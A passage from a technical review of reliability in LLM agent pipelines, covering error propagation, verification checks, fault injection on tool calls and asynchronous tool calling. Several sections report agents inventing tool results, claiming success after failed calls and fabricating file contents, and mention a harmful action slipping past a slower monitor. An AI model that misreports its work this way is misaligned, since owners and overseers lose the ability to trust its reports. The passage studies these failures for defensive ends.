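| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 points in all, and more than half of the fall came between the researcher and the analyst, where plain figures turn into calculations. The reviewer made little difference because it edited the text without transforming it. In the final reports, both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

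Better models found more errors, at least in the researcher's output. When Singh and Pawar gave that output to four other models, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar infer that detection has a ceiling no model can exceed, since a plausible wrong amount looks just like a correct one. This is convincing for a model that has no source to consult. But they did not measure how many errors Qwen3.5 would detect in the final report. They projected their estimate of only 60% to 65% from the decline in the table.

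Some errors may also have escaped detection because the wrong figure was no longer in the text. In a separate run without any checks, about 39% of the planted figures had disappeared by the final report. That run used Gemini 2.5 Flash at every stage, so its results do not apply exactly to other setups. An error can still do harm after the wrong figure disappears. A report can omit the wrong cost but keep the conclusion that costs are rising, just as a payment decision can say "within the delivery allowance" without giving the total it depends on.

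*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that went wrong in this way without a planted error. It produced a confident probability because its later stages did not check that the earlier evidence had any substance.

### Early checks and late checks

Singh and Pawar used the Gemini pipeline to compare three arrangements: no checks, a single check on the finished report, and boundary checks at all three handoffs. A boundary check examines one stage's output before the next stage uses it. Every check was a program that compared figures with reference values.

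| | No check | End check | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The experiment does not establish this, because the arrangements also differed in what the checks could do. The boundary checks attached corrections for the next stage to use. The end check could only flag errors, and no later stage acted on them. The report therefore stayed the same, so the difference of 2.3 points from the unchecked pipeline is presumably random variation. A fairer test would have sent the finished report back for correction. This might have removed many errors, since Singh and Pawar counted an error as surviving when the wrong figure was still in the report.

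Their other argument for early checks is that the boundary checks missed more errors at each handoff: 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. They take the last figure to mean that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative. But judging by their confidence intervals, these are shares of all 346 planted errors, including those the pipeline had already removed. Only about a quarter of the wrong figures were still in the writer's text, so the 10.7% of errors that the check flagged there amount to more than 40% of those that remained. In the earlier experiment, where nothing removed errors along the way, a similar comparison found 65.0% of the errors in the writer's text.

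The boundary checks also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the share of errors that escaped all three would have been

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106,

and the checks would have caught about 89% between them. They caught 76.9%. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% by itself, so the other two added about five errors out of 346. Singh and Pawar attribute part of the problem to rounding and to changes of format or unit, and a program that cannot match "71200" with "$71.2B" will probably fail each time it runs. In the same way, three checks of an invoice against the same outdated order would all give the same wrong answer.

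Singh and Pawar advise builders to invest first in the check after the researcher. They may be right, but they never ran a pipeline with only that check. The check flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% of the wrong figures were still in the analyst's output. Much of the improvement came later, so the repeated corrections may have been necessary.

The survival rate of 16.2% is probably close to a best case, because the checks used the benchmark's reference answers, which a company using the pipeline would not have. For an invoice agent, the purchase order is a partial substitute. It records what the company agreed to pay, which may differ from what the invoice says. The planted changes to amounts were also large, and Singh and Pawar expect their checks to catch fewer errors of less than 5%. The boundary checks ignored differences of up to 2%, and the extra $100 in the example is 2.1% of the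 correct total.

The checks rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions. In 87 of the 266, however, the next stage removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps explain much of the lower quality score, which measured internal consistency without reference to the correct figures. A coherent report based on a false number could therefore score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

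### How the arrangement of agents matters

Singh and Pawar's stages form a single line, but agents can also work in other arrangements. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. Independent agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. Decentralised agents debate with one another. In a centralised system, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results. A hybrid system adds direct exchanges between the other agents. The study covered 260 configurations of nine models and six benchmarks, with the same average token budget for every arrangement.

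People often quote Kim and colleagues' finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised ones only 4.4-fold. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Kim and colleagues estimated them from execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. They estimate that the task failure rate itself rises by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they publish imply an even smaller increase for most arrangements, as the last column shows.

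| Arrangement | Average success rate | Amplification estimated from traces | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

If a single agent fails on 5% of tasks, a factor of 17.2 would suggest that independent agents fail on 86%, while a factor of 1.18 gives 5.9%. The trace-based factor had no significant effect of its own on success in the study's statistical model (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence that amplification does not matter, because Kim and colleagues used one value per arrangement for all benchmarks, so the model included only five values of the factor.

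Cross-checking seemed to reduce wrong numbers a little. Kim and colleagues measured numerical drift, in which rounding or conversion mistakes accumulate until a result is more than 5% off. The rate was 18.3% in centralised and decentralised systems, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% at baseline. It rose to 26.4% in hybrid systems, so more communication between agents did not always help.

Results varied by type of task much more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, centralised agents scored 0.631 and single agents 0.349, an improvement of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, all four multi-agent arrangements did worse than a single agent. Independent agents scored 0.170 and single agents 0.568, a drop of 70.0%. Kim and colleagues explain that agents can research the parts of a financial question in parallel, whereas each step in PlanCraft depends on the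 one before. Paying a single invoice is more like PlanCraft, since the payment depends on the decision and the decision depends on the order.

Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that extra agents help less once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. The disadvantage of independent agents may depend on the model. In a test of three newer models on one benchmark, independent agents did worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, but slightly better when both used Gemini 3.0 Pro or Gemini 3.0 Flash.

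### Leaving fewer decisions to the model

In the invoice example, the wrong total became hard to recognise partly because the reasoning module passed on its conclusion without the line items behind it. Singh and Pawar suggest that passing structured data with its sources could prevent this loss of information, but they did not test the idea. Barrak compared a simple handoff with a structured one, in which software validated each answer and passed it on in a consistent format. In a chain of three Claude models, the structured handoff raised accuracy on programming questions from 61.4% to 97.6%, but accuracy on logic questions stayed at about 79.5%.

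A builder can go further and let ordinary code make some of the decisions. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested this on turning plain-language questions about a program's code into queries for Joern, a code-analysis tool. In the direct design, the model wrote the query itself. In the structured design, it filled in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary code built the query. In the agentic design, the model had five tools and up to ten steps to find the answer. Narasimhan ran 20 tasks three times with each of four open models and measured how often the result was correct.

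| Model | Direct | Structured | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | Excluded after technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The structured design did best with all three models, and with each one it could solve every task that the agentic design solved. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the agentic design used about eight times as many tokens on average.

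The structured design improved the two small models' accuracy only slightly, but it made many of their errors detectable. When Qwen 2.5 7B wrote queries directly, all of them ran, and 68% returned a wrong result without warning. When it filled in the form instead, the software rejected 35% of its attempts, and 30% returned a wrong result without warning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong results returned without warning fell from 70% to 18%.

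Narasimhan suggests that the agentic design did badly because errors compounded from step to step, but acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate this cause. This caution is reasonable because Qwen 2.5 72B took 4.8 steps on average, and 90% accuracy per step would give a success rate of about 60%, compared with the observed 25%. Compounding alone would explain the result only if accuracy per step were about 75%. Narasimhan also saw agents explore in loops, draw wrong conclusions from large tool results, and misreport a correct intermediate result in the final answer. A value can therefore go wrong between two steps of one agent as well as between two modules.

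The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the agentic design. Its answers were free text, which is harder to match with the expected output. A more lenient comparison raised its score with Qwen 2.5 72B to 35.0%, still below the other two designs. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at using tools. Most importantly, Narasimhan wrote the code behind the form by hand to cover all 20 tasks, and limits the claim to fields with enough formal structure for this. Where nobody can list the possible requests in advance, a model's ability to plan and improvise is still valuable. An invoice agent needs both ordinary code, to look up an order by its number and multiply 40 by $120, and a model, to interpret a supplier's handwritten note about a replacement delivery.

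## What agents do when a tool fails

When a call for a purchase order times out or returns last month's version, the agent's next step largely determines whether the fault becomes a failure. Such faults occur unpredictably, so researchers cause them on purpose and observe how the agent responds. This method, called fault injection, is much older than language models.

### How researchers inject faults

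The usual way to simulate tool failures is to place a program between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) describe one such program, MCP-Injector, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and requires no changes to the agent or the tools. For each call, MCP-Injector reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, forwards the call or interferes with it, and logs what it did. It can return an error, delay or withhold the response, alter a few characters, replace words and numbers with wrong ones, or return the wrong type of data.

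To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues classified problem reports from 1,774 open-source collections of MCP tools. Explicit errors make up 71% of the mix, wrong or malformed content 19%, and slow or missing responses 10%. Permanent faults account for 91%, partly because people are more likely to report a fault that persists. The mix is therefore a stress test and does not show how often tools fail in normal use.

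*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a fault-free run, then repeats the task with the recorded responses, changing exactly one, to separate the effect of a fault from ordinary variation between runs. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.

The simplest way to score such a test is to check whether the agent still completes the task. But an agent that never detects the fault then gets the same score as one that detects it and can't find a way around it.

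### Noticing, changing plan and recovering

Kraishan, whose fault-free runs showed how much agents vary, also measured these stages separately. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel services and other environments whose final state a program can inspect. The six models attempted each task without a fault and with each of four faults: a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed parameter, and a plausible wrong value. To produce the wrong value, the software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Including repeats and a second version of the prompt for two models, there were 1,920 trials.

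An agent counted as noticing if what it wrote next treated the result as a problem. Another model judged this without knowing which trials contained faults, and agreed with a human on 86% of a sample. An agent counted as changing plan if its next action used a different tool or different arguments. It counted as recovering if the environment ended in the same state as in the same model's fault-free run.

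| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Reached the fault-free state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials with no fault. If agents would have flagged that last share of the wrong-value trials anyway, they detected the wrong value itself in only about 44% of the rest. The three loud faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often, so noticing a fault seems to depend on the error message.

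Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The other three recovery rates are close to the 63.3% agreement between fault-free runs. The rate for wrong values can include runs that misinformed the user, because the fault changed what the agent read but left the environment intact. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user still counts as having recovered.

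Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed a fault and in 55.7% when they did not. This comparison can mislead because it combines different kinds of fault, and some, such as a missing tool, are easy to notice but hard to work around. For the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant, so noticing may help, but this experiment does not establish that.

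### Reasoning models and instructions to check

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the others, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The Qwen3 pair showed the largest differences.

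Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning does more to produce alternative actions than to check returned values, but the measures allow other explanations. An agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counted as not noticing. An agent that received a plausible but wrong value and went on to its next step counted as changing plan, because that step differed from the last one. A reasoning model is therefore not a safeguard in itself, but it is uncertain whether it notices fewer faults.

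Kraishan also tried adding a line to the Claude pair's prompt that asked the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The rate of noticing failures rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary model and 2.5 in the reasoning model, both within the range of chance. For wrong values, the rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one wording and one family of models.

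*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer dishonest answers when it had to state whether a retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. The model had to call a tool for an exact value, such as a bank balance, and the tool never returned a usable one. An answer counted as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool had not supplied or blamed a restriction that did not exist. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool's response had the status "error", but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and the value was redacted. The instruction reduced the rate across all eight kinds of fault from 14.1% to 0.9%.

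The two results are compatible because a model that has to declare a status can detect that a redacted balance is unusable, whereas Kraishan's wrong values looked normal. The instruction may do little for an invoice agent that receives a complete but outdated purchase order.

### Faults without an error message

Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness in other models. They wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of 12 faults and ran five agents on all 120 scenarios. To pass, for example, an agent had to report a timeout without inventing a value, or point out that a figure was old.

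| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Defective data (of 40) | Malicious content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-and-act loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on defective data, meaning results that were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario the user asked for the most recent population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as the current population. Each fault had ten scenarios, so small differences between agents mean little, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves.

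*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used real files and databases and graded the final answers of 2,100 runs with faults. It classed each answer as correct, an honest admission of failure, or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When agents were denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest admission of failure and 15.3% in a fabrication. When the tool returned incomplete data, 38.3% ended in a fabrication. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had received.

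The agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and uses it in later steps, a mechanism Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". In 91% of runs with incomplete or malformed results, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. These faults were permanent, so the agent needed another source to compare the data with.

They also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The evidence for this is thin, because fault type explains only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%. The difference also depends heavily on one fault, incomplete data. Across the other eight faults, fabrication ranged from 6.1% to 16.4%, which is narrower than the range across the four models, from 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

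### When every tool stops working

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in 1,350 runs. They combined each model with three harnesses and 25 tasks, and ran each combination three times without a fault injector, three times with the injector idle, and three times with it injecting faults. A judge model scored task completion out of 10, and faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23. Yet 93% of the runs with faults still finished, so most of the damage was to the quality of the answers.

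The size of the drop is a poor measure of how well the agents coped. In this experiment, a permanent fault left an agent with no working tool, because it affected every tool and every later call. Nearly two thirds of the faults the software selected were permanent. In a task that needed a map service, one agent explained that it could not use the search tool and offered to try another approach. The judge gave it zero on every measure, although an owner might well prefer this response to a guess.

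One measure of robustness to faults is the share of its fault-free score that a model keeps when faults occur. The larger model did not keep a larger share. The estimated difference between the models was −0.01, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. A larger model also has little chance to do better when no tool works. This result therefore does not fully support the paper's subtitle, *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*.

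In the logs, agents tried a different tool after 57% of faulty calls, called the same tool again after 21%, and stopped calling tools and answered after 22%. Their response depended largely on the harness. In one harness, which prompted the model for a new list of planned calls in every round, agents switched tools after 68% of faulty calls. In the other two, built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain, agents stopped calling tools and answered after 49% and 44% of faulty calls, respectively.

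Agents were poor at diagnosing tool faults. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never identified a fault as permanent. It tended to attribute the failure to the arguments it had passed and change them slightly, and in one run it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. A recovery policy in the harness could determine whether to retry, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

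### How agents invent tool results

An agent can also report the result of a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied this in 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The models wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness interpreted. For example, a model would request the weather in London and, instead of stopping for the result, continue with a final answer that included a temperature. The harness checked for a final answer first and ended the task when it found one, so the request never ran. Of the 469 runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran, 462 had a request and a final answer in the same piece of text.

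The share of runs with invented results ranged from none for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. These are lower bounds, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. They also reflect the harness used. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it could return calls as separate structured messages. A harness that stops the model after each request, or rejects a final answer that follows an unexecuted request, would prevent much of the problem.

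An agent that invents results can look robust. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one argument in the first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run's calls all passed validation, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and agents rarely repeated the call with the right argument. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share hardly changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%. The model ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt.

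Agents also invent results after a real tool failure. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, a call to validate a schedule timed out, and Llama 3.3 70B reported that the schedule was valid and that it had created the schedule. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that failed to download a file, made up the contents, saved them as a file and reported success. Such a file is worse than a false statement because later steps may treat it as genuine.

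### Whether the agent could have known

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's use of an injected wrong value does not always show that it ignored evidence. If a tester changes the total on a purchase order and the agent has no other copy, even a careful agent would use the wrong total. They therefore accept a test case only if the agent could find contradicting evidence through its normal tools before it first uses the value. They also record whether and when the agent found that evidence in each run.

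The researchers created 120 test cases in the retail and airline environments of τ-bench and ran five models on them, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults. The main results use one run of each case per model.

| Injected fault | Where the agent could find the evidence | Runs that relied on the wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated before the outbound one | In the same tool result | 149 of 149 |
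| Wrong type of payment | In the same tool result | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | In the product record | 47 of 58 |
| Booking unchanged although the tool returned "success" | In the reservation, if the agent read it again | 101 of 141 |

The wrong return date is the clearest case of an agent disregarding evidence, because the outbound date in the same result showed that the return date was impossible. The unchanged bookings are harder to interpret, because the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of the 101 runs where it relied on the false report of success. It saw the reservation only afterwards in 27 runs and never saw it in 57. In those 84 runs, a step that read the reservation again before the agent replied would have supplied the missing evidence.

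Late evidence still changed what agents said. By the end, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the reservation afterwards no longer claimed that the change had gone through. He et al. distinguish correcting a statement from preventing the error and from repairing its effects, such as by recovering a payment.

The objection limits what the other experiments show. The 41% of Kraishan's wrong values that passed without comment shows how often errors get through, which matters to an agent's owner as much as carelessness does. But it doesn't measure carelessness, because some of the altered numbers may not have contradicted anything the agent had already seen. The population question is a fairer test of attention because the tool's response included the year.

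The models that He and colleagues tested include the newest in any of these studies, and they differed widely in how they handled the unchanged bookings. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before replying in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it and relied on the false success in all 30. GPT-5.6 Terra relied on it in all 25 and usually read the reservation only afterwards. When the researchers removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs that relied on the false success rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

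None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Most used small, inexpensive or older models, so their results may overstate how often the best current agents fail. But better models do not reliably remove the problem. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly twice as many correct answers as Llama 3.1 70B but fabricated about as often (19.0% of runs, compared with 18.7%). The 149 runs that accepted an impossible return date included every run of that test by GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

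## Tool calls that do not make the agent wait

In most of the experiments so far, the agent waited for each tool to return a result before taking its next step. Waiting keeps the order of events simple, but it is slow when tools take several seconds. Builders therefore let agents run several calls at once, or use non-blocking calls and continue before the results arrive.

### Four ways to make three calls

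Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent aloud to handle an invoice. The agent looks up the supplier (2 seconds), fetches the purchase order (5 seconds) and searches past payments for a duplicate (8 seconds). The model needs 1 second to write each request, 4 seconds to check the arithmetic on the invoice, and 1 second to write its decision once it has every result.

If the calls run one after another, the clerk waits 3 + 15 + 4 + 1 = 23 seconds. If the model writes all three requests in one turn and the harness runs them in parallel, the model waits only for the slowest call, and the clerk waits 3 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 16 seconds.

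With non-blocking calls, each call starts as soon as the model has written the request, and the harness notifies the model when a result arrives. The model checks the arithmetic while the calls run. The duplicate search, which is the slowest call, runs from second 3 to second 11, so the decision is ready after 12 seconds. If the model had requested that search first, the decision would have been ready after 10 seconds.

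Speculative calls start before the agent has its full instructions. If the clerk mentions the invoice number 4 seconds before finishing the request, the agent can begin its lookups then and answer 8 seconds after the clerk stops speaking.

| | Independent calls | Each call needs the previous result |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 23 s | 23 s |
| In parallel within a turn | 16 s | 23 s |
| Non-blocking | 12 s | 19 s |
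| Speculative, with a 4-second head start | 8 s | 15 s |

Parallel calls save no time when one depends on another, because the model cannot write the second request until it has seen the first result. Non-blocking calls still save 4 seconds, because the agent can do the arithmetic while it waits. If the arithmetic also needed the last result, non-blocking calls would save nothing. The speculative head start saves time only if the clerk does not go on to name a different invoice.

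Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, give a formula for the largest possible speedup:

R = (T_model + T_tools)/max(T_model, T_path).

T_model is the time the model spends writing, T_tools is the sum of all tool times, and T_path is the time for the longest chain of calls that must run in order. In the example, T_model is 8 seconds and T_tools is 15 seconds. The limit is 23/8, or 2.9, for independent calls and 23/15, or 1.5, for the chain. With independent calls, the non-blocking agent achieves 23/12, or 1.9, because the formula assumes that writing and waiting overlap completely, but no call is running while the model writes its first request or its final decision.

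### From dependency graphs to futures

In LLMCompiler, a system from 2023, a planner model lists in advance the calls that a task needs and marks which ones use the results of others. Another component starts each call once its inputs are available, and an executor runs independent calls in parallel. LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, makes a call and reads the result before continuing, and its accuracy was up to about 9% higher. But the model still stops writing while the planned calls run.

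*Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) describes a system, AsyncLM, that removes that pause. The model continues writing after a call, and the software inserts the result into the text as an interrupt when it arrives. An interrupt could garble a half-written request, so the software holds interrupts back until the request is complete. When the model can do nothing more without a result, it writes a marker called a trap and pauses. AsyncLM also puts the longest call first, which saved 2 seconds in the invoice example. AsyncLM was 1.6 to 5.4 times as fast as sequential calls and up to 2.1 times as fast as parallel ones, and Llama models fine-tuned for the new format kept their accuracy. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to work with asynchronous tools.

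Feng and colleagues avoid such training. Standard interfaces require a result immediately after every call, and their system, AsyncFC, satisfies this requirement with a future, a placeholder for a result that has not arrived yet. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

1. The model requests the supplier's record. The software starts the lookup and immediately returns a label for the future result.
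2. The model requests the purchase order and gives this label in place of the supplier's number. The software holds the call until the number arrives, then fills it in and starts the call.
3. Between the model's turns, the software adds a message with the value of every future that has resolved.
4. If the model needs a value before it can continue, it calls a special function that waits for it.

With futures, the model can write all three requests in the dependent chain during the first 3 seconds, and the decision is ready after 17 seconds instead of 19.

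AsyncFC must also determine which calls can safely run at the same time. A developer can label each tool with the data it reads and the data it changes. If one call changes data that another uses, AsyncFC runs them in the order the model wrote them. It treats an unlabeled tool as if it read and changed all data, so calls to that tool never overlap with other calls, but the model can still write while they run.

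A missing label therefore only slows the agent down, but a wrong one can let two conflicting calls run at the same time. Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label a benchmark's tools and compared the result with human labels for 1,812 pairs of functions. The model missed about a fifth of the real conflicts. The agent's accuracy was 68.0% both with these labels and with ordinary parallel calls. So the missed conflicts apparently did little harm in that test, although missing even one between a payment and a check for duplicate payments could be expensive.

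### Starting early and holding back

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents speculative tool calling for voice assistants, where even a one-second pause feels long. The agent starts working while the user is still speaking. The software immediately runs tools that only read information, but it holds back tools that change something until a commit point, when the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped editing its earlier calls. Processors similarly buffer a memory write until the instruction behind it is final.

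Suppose the clerk says "Pay the furniture supplier's invoice" and then adds "actually, just check it". The agent has already looked up the order and written a payment request, but the payment has not started. The model removes the request by its number, and the software cancels any calls that depend on it. If the clerk had corrected the invoice number instead, the model could have replaced the earlier lookup. The software would then have discarded the old result if the model had not yet seen it.

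The commit point protects against incomplete instructions but not bad decisions. If the agent has matched the invoice to the wrong order, the payment still goes ahead once the clerk finishes speaking. The protection also depends on developers classifying each tool by hand as safe or unsafe to run early.

| System and model | Test | Speedup | Accuracy with waiting | Accuracy without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
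| AsyncFC, GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 1.40 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| AsyncFC, GPT-4o | Web search | 1.26 | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| AsyncFC, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-turn tool use | 1.17 | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Speculative, OpenAI Realtime API | HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 1.3 | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Speculative, OpenAI Realtime API | TinyAgent (personal-assistant tasks) | 1.7 | 54.9% | 53.2% |
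| Speculative, Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 2.2 | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| Speculative, Qwen2.5-3B | TinyAgent | 1.6 | 65.6% | 62.1% |

The speedups are not directly comparable because the tests used different baselines and some of the delays were artificial. On SWE-bench Lite, running the calls within each turn in parallel gave a speedup of only 1.04×, so most of AsyncFC's gain came from not waiting between turns. AsyncFC's accuracy on that benchmark differed from the baseline's by one task in 300.

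Speculative calling reduced accuracy in all six of Hooper and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Small models also needed special training. With only ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.3% on TinyAgent in speculative mode.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same programming ideas to the model's own work. In its framework, AsyncLLM, a developer writes an agent as several coroutines, which are routines that run side by side and can pause until something happens. Each coroutine runs the same model, writes to its own block of memory and can read other blocks while they are still being written. In one example, a "thinker" works on a problem and signals after each paragraph, and a "writer" then summarises the new reasoning for the user. A lock can ensure that only one coroutine at a time changes a shared report.

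AsyncLLM makes an agent quicker to react but does not speed up its tools. Yakushev and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks of finding faults in a live stream of system logs. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an agent that read the whole stream before answering solved 61.8% of the tasks and needed 8,452 forward passes (runs of the model that normally produce one token each). The AsyncLLM agent solved 55.9%, two tasks fewer, with 3,837 passes, and answered after about 55% of the log on average. A sequential agent that could also answer early solved 47.1%. AsyncLLM mainly saves time, since each pass served about two coroutines on average. Yakushev and colleagues warn that an agent built this way may carry out a harmful action before a slower monitoring coroutine can stop it.

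### Faults that come from not waiting

The simplest new fault is acting on a result that has not arrived. While an order lookup is still running, an agent may make up a plausible total and compare the invoice with it. An agent can also finish its task while a call is still running and never see the result.

Two calls can also change the same record. Suppose a purchase order has $10,000 left to spend, and the agent processes invoices for $4,800 and $3,000 at the same time. Both calls read the balance as $10,000, so one writes back $5,200 and the other $7,000. Whichever writes last sets the final balance, which should be $2,200. This is a race, a fault in which the outcome depends on which operation finishes first.

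Results can arrive in a different sequence from the calls. If the agent looks up a purchase order, the buyer amends it, and the agent looks it up again, the reply to the first lookup may arrive last. An agent that treats the last reply to arrive as the most recent version will then use the old order. A version number from the database would let the harness discard the outdated reply.

When one call in a batch fails, repeating the whole batch also repeats the calls that worked, including any that changed something. AsyncFC cancels only the calls that depend on the failed one, and its messages to the model show whether a call failed or was cancelled.

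When a tool call times out, the harness stops waiting, but the tool may still be working. If the agent repeats the call, it may receive both replies. This is usually harmless for a lookup, but a repeated payment request could send the money twice.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle late and unreliable results. In its 200 tasks, a main agent delegates work to subagents and continues while they run, so a subagent's report resembles the result of a long tool call. The software holds each report until the main agent reaches a planned point, such as after it has saved an earlier version of the work. Half of the score, which runs from 0 to 100, depends on the final outcome of the event, and half on whether the agent made the necessary changes, preserved valid work, avoided forbidden side effects and checked the result.

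| What arrives | Example | Average score of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| A late but authoritative result | An invoice's fields arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | 29.1 |
| An outdated result | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| A conflicting result | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a fault | 31.2 |
| A repeated result | A completion message arrives a second time | 8.6 |
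| A failure | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order | 12.2 |

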